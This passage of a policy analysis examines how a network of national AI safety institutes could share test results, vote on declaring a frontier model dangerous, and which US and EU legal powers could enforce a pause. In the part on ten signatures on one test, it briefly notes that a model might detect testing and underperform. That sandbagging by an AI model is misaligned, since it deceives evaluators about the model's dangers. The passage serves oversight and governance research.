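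Trade secrets are a concern even when friendly governments share evaluations. A detailed evaluation can reveal when a company plans to release a model, how its safeguards work and what it is bad at. France has a frontier developer, Mistral, so an American competitor might reasonably ask who in the French government would see its evaluation. A short statement that the model had exceeded an agreed danger level would reveal less, though the company might well object to it more because it could help trigger a pause.

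Secrecy laws are harder to negotiate around. A serious test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one, and the test questions may themselves be secret. The same is true of tests for some cyberattacks. CAISI can do this work in classified environments because it belongs to the US government, but it can't freely share the transcripts with the nine foreign institutes. Four Network members (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and have long exchanged secrets. The other six would probably receive less detail, and receive it later.

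After the members' San Diego meeting, one of their open questions was what evaluators should share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, is the fullest answer so far from a member. It recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, attack methods and test questions that developers could train on. It also distinguishes between three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive sensitive material under controls.

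The paper names the Network's members as suitable recipients of results that document jailbreaks. This is helpful because at least one member has said in writing that the others are fit to receive such material. But the paper covers what an evaluator would be wise to share, not what a contract with a developer or a secrecy law allows. Such contracts and laws are the main obstacles for an unreleased model.

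The Canadian institute advises evaluators to withhold a large part of their test sets. This protects the tests but makes them harder for others to repeat. Sharing the withheld questions privately within the Network would help, although each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

### Relying on a test that someone else ran

If institutes cannot share the evidence behind their test results, they have to trust one another's results. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop that discussed classified material and information-sharing, and at which experts saw a possible role for a network in coordinating evaluations internationally. One way to coordinate while preserving secrecy is mutual recognition, under which an institute accepts another's test result without repeating the test.

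Since the 1980s, chemical regulators have accepted safety tests from laboratories in other member countries under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The laboratories must follow common test guidelines and rules of good practice, and national inspectors check them. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

An AI institute would need to know at least five things before it could put its name to a foreign test:

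- Which model the testers examined, in which version and with which safeguards, and how they knew that the company had not given them a weaker one.
- What counted as success, and whether they fixed the danger level before they saw any results.
- How much time, computing power and skill they spent on getting the best out of the model, since differences in effort alone moved scores by more than nine points in the Network's pilot.
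- How uncertain the result is, and whether people checked the automated grading.
- What the developer forbade, whether it could edit the report, and what other ties it has to the testers.

The Canadian paper asks evaluators to disclose most of this. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that testers who refine their methods as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Very little of this would help anyone build a weapon. Where the questions are too dangerous to share, the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests describing how the evaluators created and validated them, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

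A description can still be wrong, and a foreign institute would have trouble telling. As a partial remedy, the testing institute could also run the secret test on several open-weight models and share the scores. Japanese testers who know those models well could then judge whether the test is hard and ranks them sensibly. They would still have to trust the secret model's score, but they would know much more about what it meant.

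Mutual recognition for chemicals also depends on common test guidelines and on inspectors, but the Network has no inspectors and has not yet written guidelines for agentic tests. American practice has been especially hard to judge from outside. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Unless the White House has shown them the framework privately, other members cannot know what passing its tests means.

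### Three ways to share

The most open design is to share raw results, including the transcripts, scores and software behind them, so that other institutes can find mistakes, as they did in the pilot. This should be normal practice for open-weight models and harmless tests. But if an unreleased model can break into company networks, a transcript may amount to instructions for an attack, and sharing it would face every legal obstacle. Storing it at ten institutes with different levels of computer security would also create a tempting target for attackers.

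A second design is to share only a graded verdict. The members would agree on a scale beforehand, and the institute with access would report, for instance, that a model was "above the agreed level for cyberattacks, with high confidence". The verdict would reveal little that a company or an intelligence service needs to hide, and ministers could understand it. The drawback is that members could receive a wrong result as a confident verdict, as they would have with Singapore's faulty maths score in the pilot.

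The institute also has to share how uncertain the grade is. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89. If the agreed danger level were 80, a second institute told only that the model was "above" it would not know that the model might well belong below.

The third design gives full access to the evidence to a small group with security clearances, which reports to everyone else. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS before the Network first met, discusses a tiered structure. A cleared group could check the work properly because several institutes would see the same transcripts, and the number of readers would stay small.

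Choosing the group's members would be difficult. The network's four Five Eyes members would be the easiest to clear to see the evidence, but a group limited to them would leave out every member in Asia and Africa, as well as the EU's AI Office, the only member with the legal power to demand information. The excluded governments might suspect that the group was telling them what suited Washington. Including staff on loan from other institutes would help, because a French or Japanese specialist who had read the evidence could tell colleagues at home whether the group's report was fair, without repeating the evidence itself.

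The second and third designs work better together. A small group of institutes would examine the model and the evidence, then send all ten members a verdict with its confidence interval, the five kinds of information listed above and any dissent within the group. Most members would still rely on others' judgment, but it would come from several institutes that had checked each other's work. This would probably be enough for a cautious institute to sign a statement about what a model can do.

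The institutes could prepare for this without a treaty by changing their access agreements. Each developer would agree in advance that the institute may send all Network members a verdict in a fixed form. Developers would be more likely to accept this during an ordinary renewal than during a crisis. The US government would also have to accept it, and agree that a future request to keep a model from foreign testers would not stop the institute from sending them the verdict.

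## How ten institutes could reach one decision

Even if all ten members saw evidence they trusted, the Network would still have to turn their opinions into one declaration. It has published no voting rule, no quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count), no procedure for an emergency meeting and no level of danger at which it would raise an alarm.

### What the Network's own documents leave open

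The founders left questions of governance for the launch meeting, according to NIST's fact sheet, and two years later the members have not published any answers. Britain helps shape measurement methods as Network Coordinator, but the UK government did not mention any power to summon the other members or speak for them when it announced the role. The known meetings have followed the calendar of AI conferences and summits. The members could presumably arrange a video call within a day, but they have not published who would convene it or what they could decide on it.

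The nearest thing to an alarm level is a passage on risk tolerance in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the members issued at the launch. They wrote that risk tolerance, the amount of risk somebody is prepared to accept, "can be defined in advance", so that a given level of risk leads to a particular set of safety measures. They also suggested describing example scenarios in which a model would reach the limit. A trigger for a pause could follow the same pattern. But the members did not set a tolerance, and each kept the "flexibility" to conduct and apply risk assessments in its own way.

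In the July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using average scores to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The choice would matter for a pause trigger, because a model that gives dangerous help in one attempt out of fifty can still have an average score that looks safe. But the guidance does not set a score at which testers should be concerned.

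There is a good reason for this gap. IAPS argued before the launch that choosing an acceptable level of risk is "more normative than empirical" and belongs outside the Network. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear. Governments could set the alarm level, and the institutes could then report whether a model had reached it. This is probably the right division of labour, and it would make the institutes' work easier in a crisis because they would have only a factual question to answer. But the ten governments would first have to agree on a level, and they have not.

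### What outsiders proposed in 2024

Before the launch, CSIS observed that the Network worked by default through consensus or by letting members opt in to projects. It thought consensus could encourage goodwill but make meaningful collective action difficult. In the long run, it wanted each member's influence to match its contribution of money, staff and expertise, which would probably put the American and British institutes in charge. That would reward effort, but in a decision about a pause, it would give extra weight to the country with the most developers to protect. However, CAISI has not joined a published joint test since 2024, so its influence would depend heavily on what counted as a contribution.

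CSIS also advised the members to start with clear goals and a few achievable projects, and to consider listing the specific risks they would test for. Such a list would be a natural basis for alarm levels, one for each risk. CSIS suggested regular meetings, perhaps every six months, which is reasonable for research but much too slow for an emergency.

IAPS described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for making decisions. It proposed tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with full voting rights. Countries at an earlier stage would be associate members, who could join working groups but not vote, and companies could at most be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating places. The proposal does not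 specify how many votes a decision would need.

*Safer together*, an article by authors from the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy website, gives more attention to speed. It proposes protocols for sharing data, evaluating models jointly and communicating in an emergency, so that members could respond quickly when an AI system failed or was breached. It also compares three ways to host a secretariat. Rotating it among the members would prevent any one country from dominating, but the secretariat would lose experience at every handover. A permanent office in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect it of bias. Hosting it at an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD would give it more legitimacy but might slow it down.

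The members do not appear to have adopted any of these three proposals, beyond making Britain the coordinator. The proposals were designed for a research partnership, so understandably none includes a threshold for declaring a danger.

### Who could block a declaration

Four decision rules cover most of the realistic options. In the table, the Network needs five votes under the second and third rules, but the members could choose another number.

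| Decision rule | Who could block a declaration | Whom the others could overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any single member | Nobody |
| Five out of ten | Any six members together | Up to five members |
| Five out of ten, including the host state's institute | The host state's institute alone, or any six members | Up to five members, but never the host state's institute |
| One official, advised by a committee | The official | Not applicable: the official could overrule every member |

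Unanimity is closest to how the Network seems to work now. The rule is easy to accept because no government would find its institute's name on a warning it disagreed with. But unanimity would also let a member with no frontier developers and no access to the model stop the other nine. That member could block the declaration without voting against it, by asking for another week to study the evidence.

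Under a five-of-ten rule, the Network could issue a warning over American objections, so the American institute would probably dislike the rule. In February 2026, NIST stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Government bodies normally promote their country's interests, so a rule for emergencies should not depend on members voting as neutral scientists.

The practical case for requiring the host state's agreement is that a declaration it supports is much more likely to lead to a pause. But the other members would most need a public warning when the host state was reluctant, and this rule would prevent them from issuing one together. The rule also doesn't cover a developer in Hangzhou, because China has no institute in the Network. The members would have to decide beforehand whether they could make a declaration about such a developer without the host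 state's agreement or could not make one at all.

An official with the power to decide would be faster than any vote, and could consider things a vote count leaves out, such as which institute had the best test. But the members would have to trust one person with a decision worth billions of dollars to some of their companies, so they might insist that the official come from a country without frontier developers, serve a fixed term and publish the committee's advice.

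The Network's voting rules would also need to set a quorum. If seven institutes abstained because they had not tested the model, a declaration that needed five votes would fail even if all three institutes with access voted for it. The members could count only the votes cast, but then two institutes might make the declaration on behalf of all ten.

### How many votes are enough

A simple example illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Ten institutes each test an AI model and vote for a declaration if their own test is positive. Each institute has a 0.7 probability of detecting the danger if the model is dangerous, and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm if it is safe. Their errors are independent, so one institute's mistake makes another's no more or less likely.

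The chance that at least k institutes vote for a declaration is the sum, for every i from k to 10, of

C(10, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(10 − i)

where p is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.1 for a safe one, and C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i institutes out of ten. Take a safe model and a rule that needs three votes. The chance of no false alarms at all is 34.9 per cent, the chance of exactly one is 38.7 per cent and the chance of exactly two is 19.4 per cent. These add up to 93.0 per cent, so the Network would declare a danger that did not exist 7.0 per cent of the time.

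How much confidence a declaration deserves also depends on how common dangerous models are. The last column of the next table assumes that 2 per cent of the models the institutes test are dangerous.

| Votes needed | Real dangers detected | False alarms on safe models | Chance that a declaration is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 65.1% | 3% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 7.0% | 22% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 1.3% | 61% |
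| 5 | 95.3% | 0.16% | 92% |
| 7 | 65.0% | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.8% | About 1 in 10 billion | Almost 100% |

Out of 10,000 models, 200 would be dangerous, and with three votes the Network would catch practically all of them (99.8 per cent). But it would also raise false alarms for 688 of the 9,800 safe models, so only 200 of its 888 declarations, or 22 per cent, would be right. With five votes, it would catch 191 dangerous models and raise 16 false alarms.

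Requiring unanimity would make the Network almost useless as an alarm. Its declarations would be extremely reliable, but it would miss 97 out of 100 real dangers, because ten institutes that are each right 70 per cent of the time are almost never all right at once.

Less obviously, requiring the host state's agreement means that the Network can never detect more dangers than the host state's own institute does. If that institute votes honestly and at least four of the other nine must join it, the Network detects 68 per cent of dangers and raises false alarms on 0.08 per cent of safe models. If the host state's institute signed only half of the time when its test was positive, joint detection would fall to 34 per cent.

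Whether five votes is the best requirement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the Network lowered the requirement from five votes to four, it would catch about 7 additional dangerous models out of the 10,000 and raise about 109 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra catch. Four votes are therefore better if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. Lowering the requirement again to three would add about 312 false alarms for each extra catch. Somebody might well accept that many if they fear that a missed danger could kill millions of people, but not if they expect a bad but recoverable accident.

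Frequent false alarms would also make governments more likely to ignore the next one. If the institutes tested twenty safe models in a year, the chance of at least one false declaration would be 77 per cent with a three-vote threshold and 3 per cent with a five-vote threshold. Governments would probably stop responding after two or three unnecessary pauses, and a high detection rate would then be of little use.

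The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The joint testing exercises suggest that teams in a hurry are more likely to miss a capability than to report one that doesn't exist. If each institute detected a real danger only half the time, the Network would detect 62 per cent of real dangers if it required five votes and 95 per cent if it required three. The members should measure their error rates before they set the number of votes required.

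### Ten signatures on one test

The favourable figures for four or five votes rest on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time in a group of three and 90 per cent in a group of nine. If the probability is below one half, a larger group is less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 27 per cent of the time.

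The same reasoning applies to institutes that make one kind of error more often than the other. About 70 per cent of them will vote for a declaration when the danger is real, and about 10 per cent when it is not. If the Network kept adding equally good and independent members, any required share of votes between those two figures would eventually eliminate almost all errors. Unanimity lies outside that range, and requiring it would miss more real dangers as the Network grew. With twenty members, the Network would detect fewer than one real danger in a thousand.

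This reasoning fails for the Network because it assumes that the institutes' votes are independent. Suppose that only the British institute has tested the model, and the other nine vote according to its report. All ten votes are then right or wrong together, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires one vote, five or ten. The Network detects 70 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe ones, just as the British institute would alone. If 2 per cent of models are dangerous, about one declaration in eight would be right.

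A minister who received that declaration would see ten signatures and might think it almost certain that the danger was real. If the other nine institutes had checked the British methods, they might have caught a mistake. But if they had simply accepted the British result, their signatures would make the minister more confident without providing any new evidence of the danger. The extra signatures could carry political weight in either case.

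Because so few institutes can examine unreleased models, there would probably be at most three independent tests. If three institutes test a model separately and two positive results are enough for a declaration, they detect 78 per cent of dangers and raise false alarms on 2.8 per cent of safe models. A declaration would be right 36 per cent of the time, which is much better than relying on one report but much worse than with ten independent institutes.

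Even three tests may share a weakness. They may all use the same faulty software or the same weakened version of the model, or the model may detect that it is being tested and underperform. Having different teams build different tests would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

The declaration should therefore state how many independent tests support it, as well as how many institutes signed it. Each institute should submit its vote before seeing any of the others. If the institutes announced their votes in turn, the Kenyan or Australian institute might reasonably follow the British and American ones, and the later votes would add little information.

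### Voting against one's own test

So far, each institute has voted according to its own result. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) why a sensible voter might not do this when the decision must be unanimous. Their argument concerns juries, but it applies directly to the institutes.

Suppose the Canadian institute has tested a model and found nothing wrong. Under unanimity, its vote matters only if the other nine institutes all vote for a declaration, because otherwise the declaration fails. But if nine institutes have found a danger, the Canadian test is almost certainly mistaken. With the probabilities used above, the odds that the danger is real would be about 270,000 to 1, even after counting the negative result. The Canadian institute should therefore ignore its own test and vote for the declaration.

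But every other institute can reason the same way. If every institute signs regardless of what it finds, nine signatures are no longer evidence of anything. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, voters with a negative result sign some of the time, but not always. They found that requiring unanimity can then produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

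Suppose that all ten institutes must sign a declaration, and that each wants one whenever the chance of real danger is above 10 per cent. By their method, an institute with a negative test would then sign about 61 per cent of the time. The Network would detect 29 per cent of dangers and raise false alarms on 1.3 per cent of safe models. If only five votes were needed, it would detect 95.3 per cent of dangers and raise false alarms on 0.16 per cent of safe models. Unanimity would therefore produce about eight times as many false alarms, although it is usually defended as a way to prevent them.

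Requiring five votes also removes an institute's reason to vote against its own test result. Its vote matters only when exactly four of the other nine institutes vote for a declaration. In that case, it should put the chance of danger at about 59 per cent if its test was positive and about 6 per cent if it was negative. Each institute can therefore vote according to its result, as assumed in the earlier table.

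The institutes would talk to each other before voting, which could reduce the problems with requiring unanimity. The economist Peter Coughlan argued in 2000 that unanimity causes much less trouble when jurors want the same outcome, because they can share what they know honestly before they vote. This argument is strong if the ten institutes agree on how much risk is too much. It is weaker if one of them wants to protect its country's largest companies, since that institute could exaggerate the doubts about a test during the discussion. The others might also prefer to leave it to another institute to anger the US government. A five-vote threshold would not remove these motives, but it would prevent a single reluctant institute from stopping the declaration.

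### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) already has a procedure for issuing a single international alarm based on uncertain technical evidence. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, the WHO's Director-General alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from a committee of experts.

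The process begins in the country with the outbreak. Its health officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The later steps appear in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024), which reproduces the recently amended rules:

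1. If the Director-General thinks that there is an emergency, he or she consults the country concerned.
2. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks the emergency committee for its view. The committee should include an expert whom that country has nominated.
3. The country may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement.
4. The Director-General decides, and sends the decision and the committee's views to all the countries in the treaty.

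The 48-hour limit may be the most useful part for the Network. The host state gets a hearing and a seat on the committee, but it can't block the declaration or delay it by asking for more time. A similar arrangement would give the American institute a chance to correct a mistake about an American model. The practical demands are also modest, since the committee meets by video call and shares its papers through a private website, according to slides from WHO (2023).

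The committee met on 22 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in China and could not agree whether it was an emergency. It met again the next day, after the authorities had announced new containment measures in Wuhan. By then China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. Several members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, according to the committee's statement (WHO, 2020). The chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half of the members had wanted to declare one (Down To Earth, *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*, 2020). The Director-General did not declare an emergency that day.

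The experts had all heard the same presentations from health officials in China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea, and most of the evidence came from China, so they were not making independent measurements. They disagreed about what the evidence meant and how much certainty they needed before acting. Ten AI institutes that had read the same British or American test report could easily disagree in the same way, particularly if they had not agreed on a danger level.

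The committee met again on 30 January and this time agreed that there was an emergency, which the Director-General declared the same day. China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020). Confirmed cases in China had risen nearly fourteenfold in a week, although some of the increase probably came from more testing. In the statement, WHO also praised China's government at length and asked other countries to see the declaration in a spirit of "support and appreciation" for China. China could not veto the declaration, but WHO still needed its cooperation and worded the statement accordingly.

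The Director-General does not have to follow the committee. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency, although nine committee members were against it and six were in favour. Under a majority rule, the declaration would have failed. The case is a good argument for having an official who can act when experts are divided, but it also shows how much then depends on one person.

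### Advice that governments could ignore

A WHO declaration comes with recommendations, and the Director-General's emergency powers do not necessarily create legal obligations for governments (Villarreal, 2022). In January 2020, the committee advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China the next day. Australia followed a day later, and dozens of other countries imposed their own restrictions.

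The committee had also called for early detection, isolation of patients and tracing of their contacts, but many governments did too little. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that most countries had not responded forcefully to the declaration, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many acted only after the Director-General described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal force under the treaty.

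Under the treaty, a government that significantly restricts international traffic beyond the advice must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. A government that does nothing has no equivalent duty. For an AI pause, the Network would need the opposite rule, because a host state is much more likely to do too little than too much. Governments would remain free to reject a joint declaration, but they could promise to publish their reasons, including a response to the evidence, within two days of doing so.

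A declaration from the Network would start from a weaker position than WHO's did. Countries had at least accepted a treaty that named who would make the decision and required them to share information. The Network has no such treaty, and its members' governments have not promised to read a joint warning.

### Levels of alert

After its meetings in January 2020, the WHO committee asked for an intermediate level of alert, so that experts who were worried but unsure would have something to recommend. In June 2024, countries instead amended the treaty to add a level at the top, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt society. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, said in Devex's *Will new global health rules help make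 the world safer* that by that stage it is "almost too late to do anything about it". He preferred a more gradual series of alerts, each prompting a stronger response.

The countries also changed the rule for when a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak. If the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries, whereas the earlier wording was "may". The Network could copy this, so that if a host state or developer kept testers out, that alone would lead to a notice to the other members.

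The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The date for the few that had not accepted an earlier change to the timetable is one year later (WHO, 2024). Governments could opt out, and the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, rejected the amendments in July 2025, even though they only modestly strengthened a system that leaves the final choice to governments.

Gostin's gradual approach would suit AI testing better than a single decision on whether to pause. If three institutes tested a model independently and any one positive result counted as a warning, they would catch 97 per cent of dangerous models but also flag 27 per cent of safe ones. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each warning halted training, but acceptable if it only gave another institute access to the model within 48 hours. The Network could then call for a pause only after a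 second institute had confirmed the danger with a different test.

WHO's temporary recommendations also expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. If a pause expired the same way, the institutes would have to show that the danger remained to extend it, and an unnecessary pause would delay the developer by three months at most. Limiting the harm from a mistaken pause would justify requiring fewer votes to start one.

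## What each government could do with a joint declaration

The institutes would give their governments a joint declaration. Each government could respond only with its existing powers over the people and companies under its jurisdiction.

A state's jurisdiction lets it give orders to anyone on its territory and set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. Japan can order a company in Tokyo to switch off a data centre. It can't give that order to a company in San Francisco, but it can bar that company from selling its products in Japan.

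A developer may train a model in one country and sell it in a hundred. Foreign governments are therefore mostly limited to regulating its release and sale, which come last. If the danger comes from a model that designs its own successor inside the company, that danger arises well before release, when only the host state can easily intervene.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can stop | Likely speed |
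|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | The host state | Training, internal use and release, if its law allows | About a day, judging by June 2026 |
| Refusal of market access | Any government whose market the developer wants, if its law allows | Release and sale in that market | Days for an urgent measure, months for a fine |
| Refusal of public contracts | Every government | Neither training nor release, but it costs the developer revenue | Days for new contracts, longer for existing ones |
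| Control of cloud computing | The state where the data centre stands | Training in that data centre | Days, if its law allows |
| Control of chips | The few states whose companies make chips or the machines and parts for them | Future training runs that need new chips | Months or years |

### An order from the host state

The US government used the first lever on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". Such a letter tells a single company that it needs an export licence for something specific. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

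Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Both models were offline for all customers by the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On that account, a finding by outside testers led the host state to take a model away from users worldwide, which is close to what a joint declaration would need to achieve.

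The department acted quickly partly because few people had to agree. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. On 26 June the department let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it soon withdrew the controls entirely. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss of the models had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. A mistaken pause on release could also set back those capabilities.

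The June letter would be an awkward tool for stopping a training run, because export law governs who may receive a technology, not whether a company may make it. A similar letter about a model in training would shut out the developer's foreign researchers, which might slow the work considerably, but the American staff could continue. The legal basis is also open to dispute. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress identified the basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and called this a significant new application of the law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system for powerful models without explicit authority from Congress.

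No US federal law plainly allows the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that release does not require government approval. The order also expressly rules out any mandatory licence for developing a model, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm.

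A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July would go much further. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that refused would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, and it could perhaps treat a joint declaration as evidence of an emergency. But in mid-September, Congress was far from any consensus on AI and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

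CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it can't order them to do anything. In June a House committee was still working on a bill to give it a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the executive order (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its warning would pass through few offices before reaching the official who signed the June letter.

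### The EU's power over its own market

Among the Network's other members, the EU has the clearest legal route to banning the sale of a dangerous model. Its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count online access as placing a model on the market, so an American developer can't avoid the law by keeping its servers in the United States. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within the EU.

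The Commission acts through the AI Office. After evaluating a model, it can ask the provider to reduce a risk, limit the model's supply (restrict it), stop supplying it (withdraw it), or take it back from those already using it (recall it). Recalling an open-weight model would be largely symbolic because the provider can't delete other people's copies.

The European Commission's *Article 93*, an official copy of the provision as of July 2026, calls all of these measures requests. But a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

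Fining a company takes time because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The European Commission also has a faster route, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Before opening formal proceedings, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the law.

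That provision could turn a joint declaration into a European ban within days, but it requires an apparent breach as well as a danger. The AI Act requires the providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't forbid a company to have a dangerous model. The institutes would therefore help the Commission most if they stated in their declaration that the company's safeguards had failed, as well as what the model could do.

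The Commission would also need some evidence of its own. It can ask a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under the Act has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a British test would not be enough by itself. The Commission could appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the company over at least the previous 12 months. Specialists from the British institute might be harder to appoint because of its agreements with developers. The implementing regulation allows broad access, which can include the model's weights (its trained parameters) and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do.

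The scientific panel could presumably also cite a joint declaration in a "qualified alert" to the Commission about a model. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An alert can lead the Commission to classify the model as posing systemic risk, and the stricter duties then apply.

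The EU kept these powers when it amended the AI Act to simplify it. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It delayed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but the powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and clearer powers to inspect on site and remotely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

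The Commission might not use such powers quickly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. That approach is sensible for missing paperwork, but in an emergency, dialogue could use up the time in which a ban would do some good.

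A ban would also cost a company more than a fine would. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $60 billion a year, 15 per cent of it from the EU, could be fined at most $1.8 billion (0.03 × 60). If it lost all its EU sales, it would forgo $9 billion a year (0.15 × 60), which would exceed the fine after about ten weeks. A ban on one model would cost less than a ban on all of them, but a rich company could accept the fine more easily than the loss of its EU market.

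### The gap before release

The EU's powers are much weaker while a model is in training. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Read alone, this would leave a training run in California entirely to US authorities.

The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks throughout that life. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission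 expects them to estimate this total before training starts.

The AI Office might therefore know about a dangerous training run months before the public. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice, which also asks them to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A joint declaration would be good evidence that the risks were unacceptable. But the code is a way for companies to demonstrate that they follow the law. Neither it nor the guidelines are binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

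It is unsettled whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Matteo Pistillo of the safety organisation Apollo Research sets out the arguments on each side in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act covers AI systems that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union", which seems to include a company giving its staff access to a new system. It exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow. By analogy with EU chemicals law, he suggests that it might cover small, controlled experiments but not work intended to improve a company's products. On that reading, a model that helps to build the next commercial model would fall within the Act.

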